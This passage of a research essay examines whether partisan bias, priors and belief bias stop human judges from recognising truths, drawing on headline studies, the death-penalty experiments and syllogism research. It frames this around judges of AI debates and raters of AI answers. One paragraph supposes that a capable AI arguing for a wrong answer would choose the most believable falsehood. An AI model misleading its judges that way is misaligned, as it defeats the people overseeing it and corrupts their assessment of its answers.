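The two groups agreed to settle the matter together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) analysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants in 70 ways, so that neither side could pick the analysis it liked. In all 70 analyses, prompts improved the quality of what Republicans or conservatives shared, but in half of them the effect was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, reports that prompts cut the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3 to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6 to 19.1% among Democrats. Pennycook told Fleischman that the groups never agreed on whether the difference between the parties was real.

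Prompts therefore do work for conservatives, but the effects are small for both parties. Even a small effect could be useful on a large platform, since reminders cost little and nobody has to check individual stories. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) tested reminders in advertisements shown to about 33 million Facebook users, the first trial of the method at that scale.

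*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) tested whether accuracy prompts and inoculation, a short lesson in how manipulative messages work, help people tell true content from false. Neither helped by itself, but together they improved discernment by making people believe more true content. The prompt alone may have done little because asking people whether something is true already directs their attention to accuracy.

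Inattention can't be the whole explanation of sharing either. In Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, the 289 participants who judged whether headlines were true also said, straight after each judgement, whether they would share the headline, so they can't have forgotten about accuracy. Yet d′ for their sharing was only 0.15 for congruent headlines and 0.03 for incongruent ones, far below the values for their judgements of truth. Some of them presumably wanted to express their political views or keep them private.

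The prompt did seem to make sharing less partisan: b was 0.88 among participants who made no judgement of truth and 0.48 among those who did. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the prompt made people much less willing to share anything, and someone who shares nothing scores zero for both d′ and b.

### Judges who are already paying attention

A debate judge is asked which side is right, so she is already thinking about accuracy. The inattention account predicts that reminding her about it would do little, and that her remaining mistakes come from thinking too little or knowing too little. More time, or an opponent who points out what is implausible in the other side's case, should then raise her d′ whether or not the truth is congruent. Unless her instructions mention accuracy, a rater who is asked which of two AI answers is better may be more like someone deciding what to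 share, and a reminder could help her.

However, inattention to accuracy can't explain a congruence shift in the debate judge. The participants with a shift of 0.80 were asked directly whether each headline was true. Pennycook and Rand mention Kahan's suggestion that asking about accuracy may make people more analytical and objective. If so, the shift may be larger when people aren't asked.

Careless reading doesn't explain the shift well either, since carelessness alone would make a judge less sensitive to whether claims are true without favouring one side. Congruent claims must also look better at first glance, and a difference in priors could cause that, as Pennycook and Rand suggest.

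## The view that people simply know different things

If priors can make congruent claims look better at first glance, they might explain the whole congruence shift. The mayor's supporter may have followed his career for years and seen nothing dishonest. She then has good reason to doubt the story about his brother's firm, and some reason to doubt the newspaper that printed it. His critics, who remember other contracts, have reason to believe the story and trust the newspaper. On this view, much of what psychologists call motivated reasoning is ordinary inference by people who have learned different things.

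The essay *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives a non-political example. A listener believes a friend who says she saw a coyote in Berkeley, but if she says she saw a polar bear there, he assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. She is equally reliable both times, and he has no loyalty to any theory about bears. Her report should still make him slightly less sure that there are no polar bears loose in Berkeley.

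### Doubting the claim and doubting the source

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much doubt is reasonable. Suppose a judge gives a claim, X, a prior probability of 0.8, then hears from a source she knows nothing about. She thinks the source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time).

A good source reports X either because X is true and the source is right, or because X is false and the source is wrong. The probability of one or the other is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A worthless source reports X half the time. So the chance that the source is good becomes:

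after a report of X: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

after a report of not-X: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

On this view, a judge thinks better of a source if it agrees with her and worse of it if it doesn't, and what she would like to be true doesn't affect the calculation.

The report should also change her belief in X. Before hearing it, she expects the source to be right 70% of the time, halfway between 90% and 50%. A report of X therefore raises her belief from 0.80 to 0.90, and a report of not-X lowers it to 0.63. Compare her with a second judge whose prior for X is 0.2, when both hear the source report not-X:

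| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in X before the report | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Belief in X after the report | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the source is good | 0.34 | 0.60 |

They now disagree about the source as well as about X, but both have moved towards what it reported.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same research to read. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Both groups thought the existing evidence supported their view.

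Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted it. The researchers swapped the methods for half the students, so that neither result always went with the same method. The students saw the results of each study first, then a fuller account with criticisms and replies.

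Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the average ratings, which the students gave on scales from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

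Each group preferred the study that matched its view. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes two supporters on the comparison of states. One had read that it showed deterrence and praised the "carefully selected group of states", while the other had read that it showed none and complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found much the same gaps in the ratings.

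A judge with no stake would produce gaps like these. Suppose the first judge above hears from two separate sources, one reporting X and the other not-X. The reports cancel out, so her belief in X stays at 0.80. But she now gives the source reporting X, which agrees with her, a 55% chance of being good and the source reporting not-X a 26% chance. The second judge's figures for the two sources are reversed.

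*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) makes the same point with the example of a supervisor who has heard from a dozen people that an employee is doing badly. One last co-worker then says the employee is very capable. The supervisor had no reason to trust this co-worker less than the others, but should now suspect that the co-worker is a poor judge or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

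Their model also shows why a low rating doesn't mean that the judge has ignored the evidence. When she is estimating a quantity, such as how corrupt a politician is, Bayes' theorem gives:

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

V₀ is the variance of her old estimate, a measure of how unsure she was, and V₁ is the variance of the report. Suppose a supporter of the mayor rates his corruption at 2 on some scale, a critic rates it at 7, and an investigator's report puts it at 8. If all three figures are equally uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, each woman moves halfway to the report, the supporter to 5 and the critic to 7.5. The supporter now sees only about a 2% chance that his corruption is at least 8, while the critic sees a 36% chance. The supporter therefore finds the report much less convincing than the critic does, even though it moved her estimate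 six times as far.

The students' ratings of how well the studies were conducted are harder to excuse. Gerber and Green distinguish evidence that is weak because its method is poor from evidence that seems weak because its conclusion is probably false. A prior bears directly on the second, but less on the first when the judge can read a description of the method, as these students could. If they had kept the two apart, their ratings of how well the studies were conducted should have differed less than their ratings of how convincing the studies were. The gaps in the first set of ratings were almost as large as those in the second, at 3.1 against 3.2 points among supporters and 1.8 against 2.2 among opponents. Someone defending the students could answer that a short description leaves plenty of room for hidden mistakes, and that a surprising result is a sign of one.

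### Moving further apart

After reading both studies in full, the students also reported more extreme views. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further towards it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. They reported similar shifts in their beliefs about deterrence. These shifts are much harder to explain by priors, since two judges who read the same balanced evidence should stay where they are or move closer together.

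Gerber and Green allow two exceptions. First, people may care about different things. One reader may respond to evidence that executions prevent murders, and another to evidence that courts sometimes execute innocent people. That could explain why their attitudes to the death penalty diverge, but not why their beliefs about whether it deters murder do. Second, people may trust different kinds of evidence. But Lord and colleagues switched which method supported which side, so a preference for one method would have favoured each side about equally often.

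Lord and colleagues asked the students whether their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after, so the study doesn't establish that the views really changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that made the direct comparison has found polarization. MacCoun, however, mentions one related study, on the Kennedy assassination, that found it with a direct measure. He judges the evidence strong for biased ratings and weak for polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which reports another replication, calls polarization real but infrequent.

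Outside the laboratory, Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in how many Democrats and Republicans approved of the president between 1953 and 1988. The two parties' ratings were far apart but rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77. This pattern is what one would expect if people start with different beliefs and learn from the same events.

### Why the usual experiments can't decide

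In a 1993 paper that MacCoun summarises, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler tried to give people prior beliefs that were not tied to group loyalty. He instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed participants studies that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. Participants rated the studies that agreed with them more favourably, especially if he had given them strong beliefs. No party or church had a position on either issue, so group loyalty is an unlikely explanation, although people can become attached to an opinion quickly.

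Koehler also wrote to scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics a description of a telepathy experiment, varying its quality and its result. Just over a third replied. Both groups rated experiments more highly when the results supported their own view. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though that difference was only marginally significant. Someone who thinks telepathy contradicts most of physics should hold a study that supports it to a higher standard. But sceptics and parapsychologists also have reputations to defend, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of prior beliefs as the first one does.

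The same difficulty affects most of the evidence for the identity view. Tappin and colleagues identify two standard designs. In outcome-switching designs, researchers describe identical methods as leading to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Lord and colleagues did. In party-cue designs, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile party. Either design shows the effect of a motive only if the switch changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning, a condition called excludability. But switching the conclusion also changes how well it fits what participants know, and switching the party changes what they can infer about a policy's merits.

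Measuring people's beliefs before and after they see evidence isn't enough to solve this. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers also need to know how much the evidence should have changed those beliefs, which nobody can say for a real news story. Newer experiments remove differences in prior belief by design. In one of them, *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022), partisans still trusted news more when it suited their party.

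Extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence does not reveal a motive either. Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had 54 students assess 14 short arguments on seven issues, such as the death penalty and adoption by gay couples. The students spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and thought of more objections to them. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge view, in which opponents just remember different facts, because students should then have had as many thoughts about the arguments they agreed with.

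The result fits a slightly richer version of this view, in which judges who think a conclusion is false reason that the argument for it probably contains a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. Edwards and Smith's own model includes no motive, but they leave open whether one plays a part. They found that the bias depended on how strongly students felt about an issue. But on all seven issues, students with stronger feelings also said they knew more, so it is hard to attribute the difference to feeling alone.

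People who look harder for mistakes in work they dislike are more likely to miss mistakes in work they like, even when they have a sound reason for the difference. MacCoun describes an experiment in which experts on behaviour modification reviewed versions of one manuscript that differed in their results. The manuscript accidentally contained a technically relevant misprint, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to spot it.

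### What the prior can't excuse

Bayes' theorem specifies how a judge should update a prior, but not where the prior should come from. If she gives X a probability of 0.8 because she has seen good evidence for it, she is right to doubt a source that denies it. If she got the figure from a party newspaper she never questioned, or from having wanted X to be true ten years ago, updating correctly carries the prior's error into her conclusion. In that case a motive biased her prior before the experiment began, and an experimenter who measures the prior and finds that she updates correctly will miss it.

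A difference in how bad the two kinds of error are, the other term in the threshold formula, can also justify a higher threshold. But as MacCoun points out, it doesn't justify judging the strength of the evidence differently.

A judge can also go wrong by using a sound prior twice. Take the judge who heard one report on each side and decided that the source that agreed with her had a 55% chance of being good and the other a 26% chance. Those figures already include her prior, which was her only reason for preferring one source to the other. If she then uses them to weigh the same two reports, as if she had known all along which source was better, the report she agrees with counts for more, and her belief in X rises from 0.80 to 0.87 even though the evidence was evenly balanced. A judge who started at 0.20 and made the same mistake would fall to 0.13, and both would feel that the evidence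 had supported their original view.

Lord and colleagues identify the same error. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, they write that the students' main failing was using the evidence to bolster the belief that had justified their bias, rather than processing the evidence in a biased way to begin with.

### Good priors and bad ones

A prior's effect on the truth advantage depends on whether the prior is right. The judge described earlier, who gives X a prior of 0.8 and hears one report, sides with X whatever the source says, because even a report of not-X only lowers her belief to 0.63. She is therefore right 80% of the time if claims like X are true 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time if they are true 20% of the time. A judge with no prior, who could only follow the source, would be right 70% of the time in both cases.

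The judge can still correct a mistaken prior. A second independent report of not-X would lower her belief in X to 0.42, and she would change sides, as long as she hadn't taken the first report as a reason to distrust sources that disagree with her. So a true claim that conflicts with a judge's prior can still persuade her, but it needs more evidence than one that fits her prior.

Trying to find judges without priors would therefore be a mistake. A doctor who rates a model's answers to medical questions is useful because she already knows that some of them are unlikely to be true. She will also be slower than a layman to accept an answer that correctly reports a surprising new finding.

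## Is agreement with one's politics a stronger cue than truth?

Loyalty, inattention and priors could all make judges slower to accept truths that conflict with their politics. Judges will believe these truths over falsehoods that fit their politics only if truth affects belief more than political fit does. Psychologists have measured both effects many times, mostly with news headlines, and have reached opposite conclusions. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, an article about one such experiment, mentions a 2021 review in which truth mattered more than four times as much as political fit. In the experiment itself, political fit mattered more than twice as much as truth.

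### Headlines about Trump in 2020

That experiment, reported in *When politics trumps truth* (Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, 2024), tested American adults who supported or opposed Donald Trump while he was running for re-election. The researchers looked for patterns in a first sample of about 630 people, wrote down their predictions, and tested them on a second sample of about 1,100.

The 24 political headlines were all about Trump, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. The true ones were real news. The researchers made up the false ones, intending half to be clearly fake but not outrageous and half to be outlandish, such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". They showed no sources and told participants that the study was about memory and communication. Participants rated how likely each story was to be true, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). The average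 ratings in the second sample, calculated from the statistical model that Schwalbe and colleagues report, were:

| | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.58 | 2.32 |
| False | 2.96 | 1.90 |

Participants rated true headlines above false ones, by 0.62 points when the headlines agreed with their politics (congruent) and by 0.42 when they conflicted with them (incongruent). But they rated congruent falsehoods 0.65 points above incongruent truths. This gap was equally large among Trump's supporters and his opponents. In the first sample, even outlandish congruent falsehoods scored slightly higher than incongruent truths.

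Schwalbe and colleagues also converted the ratings into yes-or-no answers, counting 3 ("reasonably likely") or more as "true". This gave an average d′ of 0.34 and a congruence shift of about 0.70. A judge with these averages would accept 57% of congruent falsehoods and 43% of incongruent truths. The d′ and the shift are probably both too low, because each participant saw only two headlines of each kind and the correction for such small numbers shrinks both estimates towards zero.

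The true and false headlines also differed in subject. All the true ones were about Trump's policies and performance as president, while nine of the twelve false ones were about his character. This difference could have made the measured effect of truth larger or smaller, and it is hard to know which.

### Larger collections of studies

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and true news scored higher in 298 of the 303 comparisons. Among the 42,074 participants analyzed individually, about 80% rated true headlines as more accurate, on average, than false ones.

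In 31 of the samples, researchers had also varied whether the news suited participants' politics. This made no clear difference to how well participants told true from false. The estimated difference was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.17. But participants were much more sceptical of incongruent news, by 0.78 on a measure that Pfänder and Altay call scepticism bias:

scepticism bias = (top of scale − average for true news) − (average for false news − bottom of scale)

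They don't compare congruent falsehoods directly with incongruent truths, but their figures allow an approximate calculation. If participants mark every incongruent headline down by some amount, the first bracket grows and the second shrinks by that amount, so the bias rises by twice as much. A rise of 0.78 therefore means that each incongruent headline lost about 0.39. Subtracting this from 1.12 leaves 0.73, so participants still rated incongruent truths about 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than congruent falsehoods.

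The 1.12 figure includes studies of non-political news, and discernment was 0.26 lower for political news than for news about COVID-19. If we subtract that 0.26 and use the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise in scepticism, incongruent truths would still be ahead by about 0.4.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, using the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Average sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, was 1.19. Agreement between a claim and a person's politics lowered the threshold for accepting it as true by 0.29, slightly more among analytical thinkers, and had no clear effect on sensitivity.

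Sultan and colleagues graded headlines in seven steps from strongly incongruent to strongly congruent, and 0.29 is the effect of moving two standard deviations along that scale. If the headlines were spread evenly over the seven steps, the effect of moving from one end to the other would be about 0.44. If most were close to neutral, with a standard deviation of one step, it would be about 0.87. Both figures are below 1.19. GPT-4 did the grading and agreed with existing labels 88% of the time. Grading errors would make the effect look smaller than it was.

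In six of the experiments, participants also said whether they had seen each headline before. They were much readier to believe familiar headlines, and their threshold for judging them true was 1.03 lower. People probably see more news that suits their side, so Sultan and colleagues suggest that familiarity could explain some or all of the effect of congruence. This would fit the view that partisans simply know different things.

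Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, drew 80 news items at random, whereas most researchers choose their headlines. Half the items came from a collection of 775,282 articles on Google News and half from three fact-checking websites. In June 2020, 1,393 Americans each rated eight of the items for accuracy from 0 to 6. Averaged across the political spectrum, truth raised ratings by 0.86 points and agreement with the participant's politics raised them by only 0.14. Political agreement mattered most to the most liberal participants, but even for them it raised ratings by about 0.56 points, compared with 1.13 for truth.

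### Real headlines without sources

The first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, which used 60 headlines, is a useful check on Schwalbe and colleagues because all its false headlines had circulated in the real world and the researchers didn't disguise its purpose. Of the 373 participants, 185 judged whether the headlines were true. The headlines appeared without sources, so participants couldn't reject a story because it came from an unfamiliar website.

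The congruence shift was large and consistent. From the reported test statistic, its average was about 1.2 times its standard deviation across participants. If the shifts follow a bell curve, nearly nine in ten participants had a lower threshold for congruent headlines than for incongruent ones. Participants who thought they were good at spotting made-up news were in fact somewhat better at it, but they were also more biased. (Schwalbe and colleagues found something similar: the participants most convinced of their own side's objectivity were the most biased.)

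Gawronski and colleagues plot the average thresholds for this experiment without giving the numbers. But their fourth experiment, described earlier, had the same basic design, and the shift in that experiment was clearly larger than the average d′. Schwalbe and colleagues' result therefore doesn't depend on invented falsehoods or a cover story.

The table shows these results alongside those of Hubeny and colleagues, described earlier. The units differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

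| | Effect of truth | Effect of political fit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemm von Hohenberg | 0.86 | 0.14 | points on a 0–6 scale |
| Sultan and colleagues | 1.19 | 0.29 | d′ and threshold shift |
| Pfänder and Altay | 1.12 | 0.39 | standard deviations |
| Hubeny and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.66 | d′ and threshold shift |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 | d′ and threshold shift |
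| Schwalbe and colleagues | 0.51 | 1.17 | points on a 1–5 scale |

Three of the rows give sensitivity (d′) and threshold shifts. In the two where politics matters more, sensitivity is lower and the shift is larger than in the third, so an explanation has to account for both differences.

### How the choice of headlines changes the answer

The effects of truth and politics depend greatly on how believable the falsehoods are. In Schwalbe and colleagues' first sample, participants gave the outlandish falsehoods an average rating of 2.11, the less outlandish ones 2.80, and the true headlines 2.95. True headlines were thus rated 0.84 points higher than the outlandish falsehoods but only 0.14 higher than the others. Political fit changed ratings by 1.20 points for the less outlandish falsehoods and 0.88 for the outlandish ones. Researchers who use only far-fetched falsehoods will therefore find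 a larger effect of truth and a smaller effect of politics than those who use more believable ones.

Pfänder and Altay excluded studies in which researchers had made up the false news, so their average couldn't include an experiment like Schwalbe and colleagues'. Nearly all the false news they did include came from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which had already debunked it, so participants may have recognised some of it. Three papers, with 10,170 participants, instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their participants were worse at telling true from false than the meta-analysis average, and they tended to believe too much.

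Two of Gawronski and colleagues' choices about which headlines to use make it more likely that b will exceed d′. They left out true stories that seemed too widely known, which probably lowered sensitivity because participants couldn't rely on remembering the news. They also kept only headlines that both sides agreed were clearly good for one party, which probably increased the congruence shift. They matched the two parties' headlines for familiarity, but people may still have known more of their own side's stories.

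Clemm von Hohenberg's random sampling has the opposite effect, because he counted an item as congruent if it leaned at all towards the participant's side, and plenty of real political news leans only slightly. His small estimate and Gawronski and colleagues' large one could both hold for the same people at the same time, since his is the average effect of political fit across the news and theirs is the effect on claims that obviously help one party.

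Even a balanced set of headlines can give misleading results if it is small. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's second study, in which Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling true headlines from false ones. He removed 8 of the 24 headlines at random, keeping the set balanced, and repeated this 500 times. The Clinton supporters' advantage was statistically significant in only 49% of the reduced sets. His test concerned differences between the parties, but researchers who compare the effects of truth and political agreement face the same problem. They also can't always predict how people will judge a headline. Schwalbe and colleagues chose half of their true headlines for being obviously true, but participants rated these no higher than the other true headlines.

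### Sources, judges and elections

The Stanford article gives visible sources as one reason earlier studies found a larger effect of truth. A reader who doesn't know whether a story is true may still know that the Associated Press is more reliable than a site she has never heard of. Sultan and colleagues found that sensitivity was 0.44 higher when headlines came with a source, but Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference, and their estimate was negative (−0.22). Both teams compared experiments that showed sources with experiments that didn't, and these experiments also differed in other ways.

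Knowing who is speaking can also make it more obvious whether a claim fits one's politics. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 Argentine voters to judge 30 statements by politicians. Half were true and half false, according to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. Participants saw the politician's name, position and photograph, but no news outlet. A separate group later rated how well each statement fitted the views of the two main political coalitions.

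Political fit lowered the threshold by 0.66 per standard deviation. Over two standard deviations, the distance that Sultan and colleagues used, the shift is 1.33, which is more than four times the 0.29 they found and larger than the average sensitivity in their study. The effect may be this large partly because Perez Santangelo and Solovey included only supporters of the two coalitions and looked for polarised people in the comment sections of news websites. Their participants may also have had good reason to trust some politicians more than others, so the shift isn't purely a measure of loyalty.

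Sensitivity (d′) also depends on where researchers recruit participants. In Sultan and colleagues' data, d′ was 0.60 higher among people recruited through Mechanical Turk than among those from Lucid, another online survey service. That difference is larger than the average d′ in any of the three studies where politics mattered more than truth.

An election may also increase the effect of politics. Nieman Lab, a journalism website, describes research in which the statements Democrats and Republicans selected differed in political slant more than twice as much during a presidential election as at other times. Schwalbe and colleagues ran their study in an election year, using headlines about Trump, one of the candidates. But Clemm von Hohenberg ran his survey in the same year and found the reverse, so timing can't be the whole explanation. Strong feelings about Trump probably contributed. When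 Schwalbe and colleagues grouped participants by party instead of by their opinion of Trump, the lead of congruent falsehoods over incongruent truths fell by about a quarter.

The response scale also makes some difference. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the gap between true and false news was 1.28 on four-point scales and about 0.91 when participants could only answer yes or no. A four-point scale captures how confident participants are as well as whether they judge the news true or false. But the scale alone wouldn't account for the difference between their result and Schwalbe and colleagues'.

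### Doubting unwelcome truths and believing welcome falsehoods

*Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* argues that partisan judges are much more prone to doubt true claims that conflict with their politics than to believe false claims that fit their politics.

Pfänder and Altay's results support this for the usual kind of headline study. Scepticism bias is zero when participants underrate true news as much as they overrate false news. It was 0.58 for politically incongruent news and −0.20 for congruent news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike but not too gullible about news they like. The second conclusion is less certain because the confidence interval for congruent news (−0.42 to 0.01) only just includes zero.

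Political bias alone doesn't produce this asymmetry, because which mistake a judge makes more often depends on how wary she is of claims in general. If she is equally sensitive to truth in congruent and incongruent claims, she rejects incongruent truths more often than she accepts congruent falsehoods when her thresholds for the two kinds of claim add up to more than zero. In Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, the average participant's thresholds add up to more than zero, and she rejects 62% of incongruent truths but accepts 48% of congruent falsehoods. Schwalbe and colleagues' average participant has thresholds of about −0.37 and 0.33, which nearly cancel out, and she makes each mistake 57% of the time.

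Schwalbe and colleagues report a different asymmetry. Political fit changed ratings of true headlines by 1.27 points and ratings of false ones by 1.07. According to the Stanford article, this means that people were more likely to disbelieve inconvenient truths than to believe convenient falsehoods. But the 0.2-point difference shows that participants were better at telling true from false among headlines that fit their politics. It doesn't compare how often people made the two mistakes.

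General scepticism also varies with study design. Pfänder and Altay found more of it when headlines had pictures and introductory text, as they do on social media, and when participants used four-point scales. The studies of newly published headlines found credulity instead. Sultan and colleagues found neither tendency overall, with participants correctly judging 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones.

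For a news reader, it matters whether rejecting true stories is more common than believing false ones. Pfänder and Altay point out that people see far more true news than false news, so rejecting true stories may do more damage to their beliefs. For someone choosing between two contradictory answers, the two mistakes are the same, because rejecting the true answer means accepting the false one, and being wary of both answers doesn't help her choose.

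### Plausible wrong answers

A capable AI system arguing for a wrong answer would probably choose the most believable one it could find, rather than one as absurd as Trump beating a chess grandmaster, and no fact-checker would have dealt with it beforehand. If both sides of a debate are copies of the same model, the judge also can't decide based on which source is more trustworthy. The closest conditions in these studies are the less outlandish falsehoods, the newly published headlines and the headlines without sources. Sensitivity was low with the first two, and also in the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues and by Schwalbe and colleagues, which showed no sources.

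The formula for choosing between two sides shows how much this could matter. The table gives the expected share of correct choices for judges with the average d′ and b from three of the sources above:

| | Truth is congruent | Truth is incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Sultan and colleagues | 85% | 74% |
| Gawronski and colleagues, experiment 4 | 83% | 43% |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | 77% | 40% |

A shift of 0.87, the largest that seemed plausible for Sultan and colleagues' data, would lower the 74% to 59%, which is still better than guessing. The other two kinds of judge would do worse than guessing when the truth was incongruent with their politics.

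These judges were partisans reading strongly partisan claims. A judge may find the truth just as hard to recognise on a question about chemistry or a computer program but have no political leaning on it, and low sensitivity alone can't bring her accuracy below 50%. Participants in the headline studies also had only the claim and their own knowledge to judge by. Good arguments could raise their sensitivity if they supported the true side, or lower it if they supported the false one.

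## Does believing a conclusion spoil the judgement of the argument for it?

Good reasons might persuade a debate judge of a truth she would otherwise have rejected, but only if she can recognise that they are good while she doubts the conclusion. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the reasons support it. Psychologists first studied it with logic problems, where the conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't.

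Suppose no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the inexpensive ones can't be. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but few people would believe the conclusion.

The same premises don't prove that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though they might seem to. Nearly everyone believes that conclusion, but if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false.

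Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave problems like these to students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most students read the premises in a short passage written like a news article. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
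|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

When the conclusion was unbelievable, students still accepted valid arguments 38 to 49 percentage points more often than invalid ones. But in all three experiments they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones, though only by four points in the second experiment. Another group of students had rated the unbelievable conclusions as only mildly unbelievable, on average about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale.

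These students are harder to defend than people who doubt an unlikely headline. An unbelievable conclusion is a sign that something is wrong with the argument, but here the problem is most likely a premise, since plenty of addictive things are cheap. The students were supposed to take the premises as given, so what they knew about cigarettes had no bearing on whether the conclusion followed.

### Checking only the conclusions one doubts

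Validity made much less difference when the conclusion was believable, at 0, 20 and 24 points in the three experiments. Evans and colleagues suggested that people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept the argument without checking it, and if they don't, they go back to the premises. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this account selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*.

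They contrast it with a second account, misinterpreted necessity, in which people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and a student who isn't sure how to answer may fall back on what she believes. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Validity then affected the two kinds of conclusion slightly more evenly (24 points for believable ones and 47 for unbelievable ones, against 20 and 49 in the second experiment), but the students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

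A third account comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, in which people reason by imagining a situation where the premises are true. For the premises about cigarettes, a student might picture some cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive, some expensive ones that are, and a casino. She then checks whether the conclusion holds in that situation. If it does and she finds it believable, she stops. If it holds but she doesn't believe it, she tries to imagine another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. To discover the mistake in the invalid argument, she would have to imagine a world where only cigarettes are addictive.

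The accounts differ on how people treat believable conclusions. If people accept them without checking, they should accept valid and invalid ones equally often, as in the first experiment. If people test every conclusion against at least one imagined situation, they should reject some of the invalid ones, as they did in the other two. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, a study of how long people inspect these problems, also counts against the simplest form of selective scrutiny. It proposes that people process logic and belief in parallel and need extra time when the two conflict. Someone who accepted believable conclusions without checking them would never notice such a conflict.

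In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, 48 students had to explain their reasoning. When discussing the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 25 of them mentioned both premises, and 24 of those 25 accepted the argument. Only 5 of the other 23 did. The premises may have guided the first group's answers, or students may have mentioned whatever justified an answer they had already chosen.

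Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person. In their third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and those who accepted one were hardly more likely to accept the other. If some people were logical and others weren't, as the recordings might suggest, students who accepted one argument would have been much more likely to accept the other.

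### Worse reasoning or a different threshold?

All three accounts assume that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that they don't, and that researchers had been misled by a subtraction. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the results of one of the 2010 experiments, which work out as follows:

| Arguments accepted | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
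|---|---|---|
| Valid | 86% | 68% |
| Invalid | 61% | 32% |
| Difference | 25 points | 36 points |

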